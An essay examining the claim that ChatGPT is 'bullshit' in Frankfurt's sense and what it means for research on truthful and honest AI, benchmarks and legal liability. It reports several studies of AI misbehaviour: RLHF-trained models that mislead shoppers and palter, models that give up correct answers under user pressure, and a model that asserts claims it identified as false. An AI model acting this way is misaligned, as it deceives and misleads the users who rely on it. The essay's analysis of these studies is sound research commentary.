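# What the claim that "ChatGPT is bullshit" implies for AI truthfulness and honesty

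## What do Hicks and his co-authors claim, and what do they say follows from it?

Large language models are programs that predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually train them further to answer as an assistant, and the best-known product of this training is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. These programs sometimes present false or invented statements as fact, and such statements are usually called "hallucinations". In June 2024, Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three academics at the University of Glasgow, proposed a different name in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They argued that language models are indifferent to whether their output is true, and that all of it, including the correct part, is therefore bullshit in a technical sense that comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. If they are right, a model does not become more honest just by giving more correct answers,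 although they do not put the point in those terms.

Others had applied the word to ChatGPT before them. Malik (2022) did so in *Mimic, Bullshitter and Machine*, less than two weeks after the release, and in 2023 the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu made much the same case against the term "hallucination" in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting*. Hicks and his co-authors added definitions and an argument meant to hold whether or not a machine can have intentions. Critics dispute the argument, and the three were still answering them in 2026 with *LLMs bullshit by design: a reply to Licon*, listed on the University of Glasgow's *Dr Michael Hicks* page.

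### How a language model produces text

The argument starts from how these programs work. Developers feed a program huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet, have it guess each next word, and adjust it according to whether the guess was right. The resulting statistical model assigns every word a vector, a list of numbers that places it near words used in similar contexts. When a user types a prompt, the program computes a vector for the text so far, estimates how likely each candidate word is to come next, adds one of the likelier ones, and repeats this until the answer looks complete. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks a word other than the most likely one. Raising the temperature makes the text seem more creative but also makes falsehoods more likely. Human trainers later judge whether the outputs are sensible speech, and developers may add restrictions,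 for example against racist remarks. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a version of the argument for general readers in Scientific American, stresses that nothing in this process checks whether the text is true.

They think we should expect the familiar failures from such a process. One of their examples comes from a 2023 test in which Alkaissi and McFarlane asked ChatGPT for evidence to support what it had written on a biological subject. It supplied five references, but none of the titles existed, and their database numbers belonged to unrelated papers.

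### Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter

In *On Bullshit* (2005, first published as an essay in 1986), Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from lying. A liar must have a view about what is true and shape a falsehood to take its place. A bullshitter doesn't need to do this, and picks or invents statements to suit some other purpose. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the divine guidance of the Founding Fathers. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot, and hardly cares what they come to believe about the Founders.

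Frankfurt also argued that most people treat a statement's falsity as a reason not to make it, even if other reasons can easily outweigh it, while a bullshitter doesn't treat it as a reason either way. This is why he judged bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lies. A liar responds to the truth, if only to conceal it, but a person who bullshits habitually may lose the habit of paying attention to how things are.

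On Frankfurt's account, bullshit need not be false. He compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing, and whose defect is "not what it is like, but how it was made". His account is process-based, because it defines bullshit by how a statement came about. An output-based account defines it by defects in the statement itself. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave an account of this kind, using the word for text that nobody can make clear. Hicks and colleagues mention Cohen's version but use Frankfurt's, and their claim about correct answers depends on that choice.

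### Soft and hard bullshit

Hicks and colleagues find two conditions in Frankfurt's essay. Much of the time, Frankfurt characterises bullshit as lacking a concern with truth. In other places he adds that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive the audience about what he is up to. Some of Frankfurt's own examples fail this second condition. Fania Pascal, a friend of Wittgenstein's, told him after an operation that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He objected that she had no idea how such a dog feels, but she was surely not trying to deceive him about that. Advertisers who suggest that smokers are as brave as cowboys do not pretend to believe it, and few people think they believe it.

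Hicks and his co-authors call any utterance bullshit if its speaker is indifferent to whether it is true. It is hard bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and soft bullshit if not. The general category is useful in practice because a listener can often tell that a speaker does not care about the truth without knowing whether the speaker also means to hide this.

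### The argument that ChatGPT bullshits

The main argument considers two cases, that ChatGPT has no intentions and that it has some. If it has none, then trivially it does not intend to convey truths, and the authors count it as indifferent to the truth of its output. If it has intentions, they follow from what its designers built it to do, which is to produce text that readers cannot tell from human writing. It would then aim to convince, and accuracy would matter only as far as it helped. Since the authors consider ChatGPT indifferent to truth in both cases, they conclude that it is "at minimum" a soft bullshitter. By their own definitions, the argument supports only the slightly weaker claim that ChatGPT bullshits in the general sense, because a program with intentions might also intend to mislead, which would make it a hard bullshitter rather than a soft one.

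Calling something a bullshitter without attributing intentions to it looks too easy, as Hicks and his co-authors notice. A rock has no concern for truth either, but nobody calls it a bullshitter, and a book may contain bullshit without being a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock or a book, generates text itself and appears to perform speech acts independently of its users and designers, and that most philosophers accept that its sentences usually mean something. A bullshitter must therefore both be indifferent to truth and produce what look like statements of fact. They leave open whether ChatGPT really expresses propositions or people merely find it convenient to talk as if it did, and they think their description is usable either way.

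A different worry arises if ChatGPT has intentions. People write true sentences more often than chance would predict, so a program that continues text in a likely way will tend towards true sentences. Hicks and his co-authors grant this but say it changes nothing, since good bullshit often contains a fair amount of truth, which makes it more convincing. A human bullshitter can be right more often than not and still not care whether what they say is true.

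That reply is reasonable, but it depends on a factual premise about what training selects for. If trainers reward a model for plausible text and truth is only a by-product, the comparison with the human bullshitter holds. If they reward true answers in particular, it is less clear that the model, if it has aims, aims only to be convincing. Hicks and his co-authors touch on this when they discuss OpenAI's plans to train models in step-by-step reasoning. They doubt that this would completely solve the problem, and add that the result might no longer be a large language model but "some broader form of AI". Their claim is therefore primarily about next-word predictors, and they do not settle how far it extends to systems with much further training.

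Hicks and his co-authors also have a fallback argument that requires no view about the program's state. A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT does not care whether it is accurate and wants the teacher to believe that an attentive person wrote it. Here the student is the bullshitter and ChatGPT is a "bullshit machine". They find this description helpful but incomplete, because a pen can also write bullshit but contributes nothing of its own, whereas ChatGPT composes the essay. They place ChatGPT somewhere between the pen and the human bullshitter.

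### Why the hard version is more contested

ChatGPT is a hard bullshitter only if it intends to mislead people about its agenda, which requires an account of how a program can intend anything. Hicks and colleagues offer two, the first of which appeals to function. Developers refined ChatGPT through something like artificial selection, and naturalistic philosophers of mind have long held that selection can give a thing a purpose, much as it gave purposes to the states of animal minds. ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech, so if such functions count as intentions, it intends to pass for an ordinary conversational partner.

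The other account is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of ascribing beliefs and wants to a system because this helps to predict its behaviour. Hicks and his co-authors argue that someone who treats ChatGPT as wanting to tell the truth will predict its behaviour badly and will try to correct its "beliefs" by improving its inputs. Someone who treats it as a hard bullshitter, they argue, will better predict when it will produce falsehoods. This could in principle be tested, but they report no experiment that compares the two approaches.

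Both routes also require that ChatGPT, in imitating a human speaker, deceives somebody about being one. Most people who open ChatGPT know that they are using a program. Deception is easier to find when a third person reads the text without knowing its origin, as with the student's essay, but then the intention to deceive is the student's. Hicks and his colleagues partly concede this when they call the hard version "more tendentious" than the talk of a bullshit machine, but they think the label is justified anyway because somebody attempts to deceive the reader "somewhere along the line". Bergstrom and Ogbunu had argued similarly in Undark that somebody must have the intent, but that it can be the designers, who build a system to impress its audience without taking care that it is right. In *For Media Students and Professionals*, a recording for journalists and publicists, Hicks is more cautious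 and says that he and his co-authors argue the hard version only "guardedly". The paper treats the difference between soft and hard as unimportant for its purposes, and none of the practical conclusions depends on the hard version.

### Against "hallucination" and "confabulation"

A person who hallucinates has a perceptual experience that doesn't match the world. In their popular article, Hicks and his co-authors give the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating towards him. His eyesight normally represents his surroundings well, but this time it has gone wrong. ChatGPT has no perception that could go wrong. A false answer isn't a malfunction either, because ChatGPT produces true answers by the same process of prediction. In the authors' view, it isn't trying to represent the world in either case.

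The technology journalist Benj Edwards prefers the alternative term "confabulation", which in psychology describes a person filling a gap in memory with an invention, without meaning to deceive. Edwards admits that the fit is imperfect, but thinks the word captures a kind of creative gap-filling. Hicks and his colleagues object that it still borrows from human psychology. They object more strongly to the suggestion that the program recalls facts most of the time and invents only to fill gaps. In their account, the program is always producing likely text, and it tracks the truth only "indirectly, and incidentally".

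This is also why they hold that a model bullshits even when it is right. A student who has not read the book might guess the date of a battle to sound well prepared. Even if the guess is correct, the student has bullshitted, because the truth of the answer played no part in the choice to give it. Anyone who rejects process-based accounts will find this odd, because it classes a useful, accurate answer with an invented court case.

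### The consequences the authors draw themselves

Hicks and his colleagues give practical as well as philosophical reasons for changing the word. Investors, policymakers and members of the public seldom know in detail how language models work, so they rely largely on metaphors to decide how to treat the models. Hicks warns journalists that the metaphor a technology company gives them may be one that helps sell the product. The authors name five kinds of harm that the wrong metaphor can do, some in the paper and some in the popular article.

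The most general consequence is public misunderstanding. People who hear that a chatbot hallucinated will think it was trying to report something and misperceived it. In their conclusion, Hicks and his co-authors predict that this will feed hype among enthusiasts and could cause needless alarm among everyone else. They connect this to Frankfurt's fear that a society that accepts bullshit as harmless will lose respect for the difference between true and false.

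In Scientific American, Hicks and his co-authors also warn against anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human features to things that lack them. They cite the ELIZA effect, the same habit applied to computer programs, named after a 1960s chatbot. Their extreme example is a Google worker who became convinced that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. They compare the risk to the false sense of security that the term "self-driving" has given some motorists. They think calling ChatGPT a bullshit machine makes people less tempted to anthropomorphize it.

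The article takes its title from a concern about misplaced blame. If people attribute agency to a program, they may excuse those who built it or chose to use it. Hicks and his co-authors consider this especially serious where language models enter health care. They take the same worry from Edwards, who observed that talk of hallucination lets companies blame the model for faulty outputs. They do not say how responsibility should be divided among developers, users and others, and they expressly set aside whether ChatGPT could itself be morally responsible.

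"ChatGPT is bullshit" also warns in its conclusion of misguided work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Hicks and his co-authors say little about which work they mean, but an earlier passage suggests one candidate, connecting chatbots to real sources to stop them from hallucinating sources. They cite tests from 2023 in which GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was connected to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha. Its answers improved moderately, but it often failed to put a problem in a form that the software could use. They argue that the model writes a database query the same way it writes to a person, by estimating what such a query would look like. This explains why access to good information need not produce good answers. However, better training could still make the queries reliable, and the tests used a model that developers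 have long since replaced.

Their remaining worry is about correct answers. Someone who thinks of errors as hallucinations, or occasional lapses in a system that otherwise perceives the facts, will take each correct answer as a sign that the system is working properly and can be trusted on the next question. Hicks and colleagues think this attitude is wrong and advise readers to be wary of relying on any of the output.

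## What does the framing imply for research on truthful and honest AI?

Hicks and his co-authors warn against misguided alignment work, but they do not say what researchers should work on instead. They cite neither the main proposal for truthful AI nor the experiments on models that tell users what they want to hear. Most of the implications of their thesis for this research therefore come from later writers or are inferred by comparing the two literatures.

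### Honesty needs beliefs and truthfulness does not

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguish two goals that are easy to confuse. An honest AI avoids asserting anything it does not believe. A truthful AI mostly succeeds in avoiding false statements, whatever it believes. In the strictest version, for every statement S:

- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
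- Truthful: if the system states S, S is true.

An honest system can still say false things, because it can be mistaken. An evaluator can test for truthfulness just by comparing the system's statements with the facts, but testing for honesty requires comparing those statements with what the system believes.

If language models have no beliefs, then nothing they state matches a belief, and every model that states anything is dishonest by the strict definition. Researchers then can't use that definition to tell whether a new model is better than an old one, because every model fails it. They can still compare models on truthfulness, by counting false statements, without settling what goes on inside the program. Neither paper draws this inference, but Evans and colleagues come close. They prefer truthfulness partly because it doesn't require understanding what it means for an AI system to believe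 something.

Evans and colleagues' other reasons would hold even if models did have beliefs. A developer could escape an honesty test by building a system whose beliefs nobody can read. A large system might output a falsehood even though none of its parts contradicted its own beliefs, much as a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who doesn't know the truth. And if training rewards both honesty and some useful falsehood, the system may come to believe the falsehood. The bullshit thesis adds one more reason for a choice they had already defended.

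Evans and colleagues' standard deliberately leaves out why a system made a statement, which is the only thing that matters on Frankfurt's account of bullshit. A student who correctly guesses the date of a battle passes a test of truthfulness but is still bullshitting. Evans and colleagues would also like AI systems to be truthful in a broader sense, which includes being open about the limits of their knowledge and not using true statements to mislead. They set this broader sense aside because they think it is too vague to enforce, but it covers much of what Hicks and colleagues object to.

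### Evans's lie is close to Frankfurt's bullshit

Evans and colleagues also redefine a lie, for machines, as a falsehood that results from strong selection for statements that serve the speaker, with little or no weight given to truth. In a footnote, they suggest a more precise test, which considers how the statement would change across many slightly different situations where the facts or the speaker's information vary. The statement is a lie if it closely follows what benefits the speaker and hardly follows the facts.

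Frankfurt would not call this lying, because a liar in Evans's sense needs no view about what is true. Evans's definition is closer to hard bullshit, because both describe statements that serve a purpose other than informing the audience. But a lie in Evans's sense must be false, while hard bullshit can be true. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's agenda. Evans's definition requires no intention, so it avoids the most contested step in the argument for hard bullshit.

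The two papers are also concerned with different systems. Evans and colleagues thought that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, mostly babbled without aim, and that its falsehoods did little harm because few people trusted it. They were more concerned about later systems that would choose statements for their effect, such as a sales assistant that makes whatever claims are likely to lead to a sale. Hicks and his co-authors would call both systems bullshitters, but the sales assistant is the more urgent research problem.

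### Can built-in checks end the bullshitting?

One philosopher who broadly agrees with Hicks and his co-authors doubts that Frankfurt's definition applies to a machine as directly as they suggest. She grants that a program without attitudes counts as indifferent to truth, although one could insist that indifference is itself an attitude. But she objects that a system without intentions is not a speaker. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may happen to form the word "hi", but nobody has said anything. If a language model is mindless, it says nothing either, so it cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

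She therefore proposes a definition that doesn't require a speaker. Under it, a language model bullshits when it answers a fact-seeking prompt, as opposed to a request for fiction, without having assessed whether the answer is true. The test is whether information that could confirm or refute the answer influences at all whether the model gives it.

By this definition, a model can stop bullshitting. In October 2023, she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. ChatGPT produced a detailed story of him falling in at a garden party in the summer of 1992. When she entered the same prompt in November, it replied that there was no widely known incident of this kind. She thought ChatGPT seemed to have begun checking its answers. Two answers cannot establish this, because ChatGPT's word choice is partly random, and its developers might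 have trained it to reject odd premises without giving it anything to check them against.

But her argument does not depend on the example. A developer could have a second program check each answer against existing texts before releasing it, or have the model pass factual questions to a search engine or a calculator. The model would then not be bullshitting, even if the answer were false and the sources worthless, just as a person who repeats a false report from a bad newspaper is wrong but isn't bullshitting. Avoiding bullshit is therefore a fairly modest achievement.

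It also leads her to think, unlike Hicks and his co-authors, that an answer is no longer bullshit when the link to Wolfram Alpha works. They focus on how the model produces text, while she considers the whole system that delivers the answer. The whole system seems the better focus for research, because it is what developers can change and what users receive.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) develops a similar idea into a research programme. It locates the problem with language models in the lack of a route for relevant facts to affect how text is produced or corrected, so the remedy is "a route, not a better attitude". Different routes should fix different errors. If a model makes fewer errors when it can look up documents, this is evidence about access to records, not about perception or experiment. A robot that breaks a glass gets immediate, specific correction, while a chatbot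 that learns from user approval gets slow, ambiguous correction. These predictions are testable, which is an advantage over asking whether a model cares about the truth.

### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference directly. Their Bullshit Index compares two things for each of a set of statements. One is the probability p that the model assigns to the statement being true, which they read off from its answer to a multiple-choice question. The other is the claim y that the model makes when it talks to a user, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The index is

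BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average probability of the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the probabilities, and q is the share of statements claimed to be true. Because r is a correlation, it lies between −1 and 1.

Consider three invented models that assign the same probabilities to four statements but make different claims about them.

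| Statement | Probability | Honest model | Lying model | Indifferent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | true | false | true |
| B | 0.8 | true | false | false |
| C | 0.2 | false | true | false |
| D | 0.1 | false | true | true |
| Correlation r | | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Bullshit Index | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The standard deviation is about 0.354. For the honest model, μ₁ is 0.85 and μ₀ is 0.15, so r is 0.7 / 0.354 × 0.5, or about 0.99. The lying model reverses every claim, which changes only the sign of r, so its index is as low as the honest model's. This fits Frankfurt's view that a liar responds to the truth. For the indifferent model, both averages are 0.5, so the claims don't help predict the probabilities. The formula fails for a model that claims everything is true, as an extreme flatterer would, because there is no μ₀ and the index is undefined.

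Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a form of training that makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. Their main experiment simulates a shop. A customer sees only the prices of three products and asks the assistant about a feature. The researchers varied whether the assistant was given private information that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or neither. They compared two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction.

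After this training, Llama-3-8b told customers that the product had the feature in 67.9% of the cases where it did not, up from 11.8%, and in 84.5% of the cases where the model had no information, up from 20.9%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, became 57.8% more frequent. For example, an adviser might mention a fund's strong past returns but omit its high risks. The estimated harm of paltering to the customer's decision nearly doubled. Customers were nevertheless happier, and more than 80% of the responses now received the top rating.

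The result is striking, but it concerns small models and a reward that tends to encourage deception, because the customers gave their ratings without being able to see the features. On the team's broader test, BullshitEval, which covers 100 assistant roles, paltering rose by only 7.9%. The paper also reports an index of 0.987 for GPT-4o and 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini, which would mean almost total indifference, but these two figures deserve less weight. They do not match the correlations printed beside them, −0.13 and −0.48, which would give 0.87 and 0.52 by the formula. They also come only from scenarios with unfavourable facts, and it is hard to detect a correlation if a model's probabilities hardly vary.

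### Does the index presuppose beliefs?

Liang and colleagues explicitly treat AI systems as agents with "effective" beliefs and intentions, capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. Hicks and colleagues leave open whether ChatGPT has any such states. Someone who denies that it does can still calculate the index, but has to describe it as measuring a kind of inconsistency between a model's output in a multiple-choice test and its output in conversation with a customer.

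However, this does not give the sceptic an easy way out. Liang and colleagues found that the training damaged the model's reports much more than its internal estimates. The model became "uncommitted" to reporting its estimates more than it became confused about the products. If those estimates follow the facts, something in the model tracks the truth, at least within this shop, and the model's indifference lies in how it uses that information. If the estimates are not belief-like, the index doesn't measure Frankfurt's bullshit. The experiment can therefore hardly support both the claim that models bullshit and the claim that they have no belief-like states.

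The kind of indifference to truth that the index measures is not a fixed feature of the technology, since the same model had more of it after a few rounds of training. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) attributes indifference to the reward, arguing that people tend to mark down answers such as "I don't know", so RLHF teaches models to sound confident and produces a "structural indifference" to truth that involves no mental states. This seems right about some rewards but too strong as a claim about all of them. If raters notice false answers and mark them down, truth affects the reward. Evans and colleagues list training on human judgments of truth as one way to make a model more truthful.

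*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers further reason to doubt that models work in a single mode that is indifferent to truth. Researchers gave three models multiple-choice questions and told them to tell the truth, to lie or to bullshit. When told to be truthful, the models chose the correct answer at least 99.9% of the time and generally wrote less reasoning before answering than in the other two conditions. Following an instruction to bullshit is a kind of acting and may have little to do with how a model behaves by default, but the models clearly used some ability to identify correct answers when told to be truthful.

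Hicks and his co-authors could reply that none of this affects their claim, which is about how a program produces text. A program that predicts words does so whether its index is 0.1 or 0.9. That reply is consistent, but if no change in behaviour could count against the claim, researchers cannot use it to decide which of two models to prefer or whether a new training method has helped.

### Sycophancy is the nearest fit

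Of the failures researchers already study, sycophancy looks most like Frankfurt's bullshit. A sycophantic model says what the user seems to want to hear, much as Frankfurt's orator says what will make him look like a patriot. Hicks and his co-authors don't make this comparison, but Liang and colleagues do, and they list sycophancy as a subtype of bullshit. Research on sycophancy predates both papers. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, and Sharma and colleagues then studied the behaviour in five AI assistants.

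A wrong answer alone does not show sycophancy, because the model may not have been able to give the right one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) addresses this by keeping only questions that a model answered correctly both before and after the options were swapped. The researchers then stated a wrong opinion and counted how often the answer changed. In all three models they tested, pressure over several rounds changed more answers than a single remark did.

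*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports a similar test in several languages. Under pressure, a GPT model abandoned on average 21–23% of the answers it had first got right. A Llama model abandoned 47–73%, depending on the language and question set. Knowledge did not explain all the differences, since a third model, Qwen, was least accurate in Japanese but also least likely to give in to pressure in that language.

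These figures support a limited version of the bullshit thesis. A model that drops a correct answer because somebody disagrees is not basing its answer on what is true. But the GPT model kept nearly four in five of its correct answers, which is hard to explain if it only produces answers that please users. Changing an answer can also be reasonable, since disagreement can be a reason to reconsider. Dropping a correct answer is a clearer sign of indifference to truth when the objection contains no argument.

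### Testing honesty separately from accuracy

Many honesty tests actually measure whether a model knows the facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test to separate the two and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

According to Scale Labs' *MASK* page, which ranks models on the test, evaluators first pressure a model to assert something false, for instance by asking it to continue a draft that contains a falsehood. Separately, in a neutral setting, they ask it about the same fact three times and add two related questions. If all the answers agree, they count this as the model's belief. In about a quarter of the cases, the prompt supplies the facts and the evaluators skip these questions. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. Its honesty score is the share of cases in which it did not lie,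 so evasive answers raise the score.

Cases in which the model has no stable belief also count in its favour. Wherever the evaluators ask about beliefs, a model without any would therefore get a perfect honesty score, the opposite of the verdict under Evans's strict definition. In practice, evasions and missing beliefs together make up only about 25–35% of responses, so in most cases the models had an answer steady enough for the test to treat as a belief. A sceptic who rejects the word "belief" still has to explain what the models contradict under pressure.

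Scores on the ranking ran from about 42 to 96 out of 100 in October 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95 when allowed to reason first, GPT-4.5 Preview scored 57, and Mistral Medium 3 scored 43. These differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that all language models are equally indifferent to the truth. Developers can also raise a model's score. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* reports that instructing models to be honest improved honesty by about 12%, and that changing their internal activations improved it by about 14% in some cases. Neither method eliminated lying.

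Progress has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a lower MASK score than those of other recent Claude models. It was more likely than those models to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) steered it that way. Its written reasoning identified the claim as false, but it went along because it judged the request "low-harm". A separate Anthropic audit found the same model less sycophantic than its predecessors, so a developer can evidently reduce one of these failures while the other gets worse.

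If the written reasoning is a fair guide to what happened, then the model identified the claim as false but let other considerations outweigh that, as a liar does, so this was not bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. It wasn't bullshit by the definition based on checking either, because the model had assessed the claim. "Indifference to truth" misdescribes failures of this kind, and giving the model better access to facts would not help.

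### Tests that reward guessing

Indifference to truth can also come from the way researchers score models. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that is only 10% sure of an answer should still guess. Developers who choose between models by such scores will favour those that guess over those that admit they don't know.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. AA-Omniscience, a factual test that Anthropic uses, gives one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero for declining to answer. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. For example, suppose two models both know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. If one declines the remaining 40 and the second guesses on them and gets 10 right,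 the second scores higher on simple accuracy, 70 to 60, but lower with the penalty, 40 to 60.

Real models show the same split. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on this test but 15th on a measure of how often a model declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was about the same. A user who saw only the correct answers would think the newer model had improved.

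## Who is responsible for false output, and does the label help set standards?

Better training and testing can make false answers rarer, but some will still reach people who act on them, and someone then has to take responsibility for the harm. Hicks and his co-authors warned in Scientific American that talking about chatbots as agents could let their makers and users avoid blame. They suggest that the real bullshitter may be the person who uses the program or the people who designed it, but they don't connect either to a legal rule or a standard for releasing chatbots. Later writers have made some of these connections, and the rest have to be inferred.

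### The user and the designer

A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT is a bullshitter, but someone who asks a chatbot a question to learn the answer is not. If that answer is made up, the only people left who could be the bullshitters are the designers, because they built the system to sound convincing.

But designers may not be bullshitters either. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, object that there is no evidence that OpenAI's developers meant ChatGPT to deceive users about its purpose. A company can care about accuracy and still release a program that produces fabricated claims, just as an engineer can want a bridge to stand and still design it carelessly. So there may be no human bullshitter even when someone is clearly at fault.

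### Is "bullshitter" another human metaphor?

Hicks and his co-authors reject "hallucination" partly because it treats a program like a person. In a 2025 response to the paper, the philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan object that "bullshitter" does the same. Wyatt summarises and extends their objection in *Output first*. A human bullshitter ignores the truth but can care about it. It is doubtful that a language model can, so calling it a bullshitter suggests an ability it may lack.

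Pantsar and Fabry argue that a metaphor helps only if the familiar thing is enough like the thing it is meant to explain. In their view, a chatbot differs from a soft bullshitter because it has no agenda and isn't engaged in any activity. This is only partly convincing, because soft bullshit requires the absence of an intention to mislead people about an agenda, and something with no agenda easily meets that condition. But the definition does refer to a speaker, and it makes little sense to criticise a speaker for indifference if it is incapable of caring.

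Their objection to the hard version is stronger. The appeal to Dennett's intentional stance shows at most that people can usefully describe ChatGPT as if it intended to mislead them, not that it has that intention. If Hicks and his co-authors appeal to the designers' intentions instead, their claim is about the chatbot's makers rather than the chatbot.

The hard version also fits badly with the worry about blame. If talk of agency lets companies off, then saying that ChatGPT intends to deceive us should let them off even more than saying that it hallucinates, because we blame people for deceiving us but not for hallucinating. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since an employer can be liable for an employee who has intentions of their own, and a chatbot's intentions likewise need not excuse the company that runs it. The problem is how people will react to the words, and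 Hicks and his co-authors cite no experiment on that.

They could avoid much of the difficulty by using only the term "bullshit machine". Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, accepts that the output can resemble bullshit but denies that the model is a bullshitter, because it lacks a bullshitter's aims. Pantsar and Fabry go further and question whether we need mental metaphors for chatbot mistakes. We may not need them to assign responsibility, since courts have so far managed without them.

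### What the courts looked at

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to a page that ruled out requests after travel, and the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

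The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. He added that customers should not have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

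Air Canada tried the kind of blame-shifting that Hicks and his co-authors fear, and it failed. Rivers treated the chatbot's answer like text on any other page of the airline's website. He could not have relied on the chatbot's indifference to truth, or even on its being a language model, because the airline gave no information about what kind of system it was.

The plaintiff's argument in Walters v. OpenAI came closer to Frankfurt's idea. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked it to summarise the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not read documents online. After repeated attempts, it stated that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl found out within an hour and a half that the accusation was invented. Walters sued OpenAI for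 defamation in Georgia. His brief, quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …"

In May 2025, the court ruled for OpenAI. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, describes its three reasons as independent:

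- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings and what he already knew.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure, he also had to show that it knew the statement was false or was aware that this was likely.
- He admitted that the output had not harmed him.

Walters's lawyer had argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. According to the ABA Journal, Judge Tracie Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent simply because it knows it can make a mistake. She relied on an expert's evidence that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors, and thought Walters's argument would amount to strict liability, or liability without fault.

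The court therefore looked for fault in the company, not in the program. ChatGPT's unreliability helped OpenAI because it gave Riehl a reason to doubt the output. The bullshit label could likewise make companies harder to hold responsible, not easier as some hope. If everyone came to regard ChatGPT's output as bullshit, people it defamed would find it harder to show that a reasonable reader would believe it. According to a commentary from AEI, an American think tank, the ruling is useful because it gives companies a reason to disclose their products' problems. But a warning helps the reader, who can check the output, more than the person the output describes, who may never see it.

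In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking it tests ChatGPT adequately for safety. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them. If the allegations are true, OpenAI looks much like a hard bullshitter. But the states don't need to show that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, because their claims concern what OpenAI built and what it told the public.

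### Liability for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, does not require proof of fault. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but a court may presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

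The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or harm to reputation, so it would not have helped Moffatt or Walters. Under its recitals, information is also not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it had printed harmful health advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. It is unclear whether courts will treat a chatbot's wrong answer as a defect in software or as mere information.

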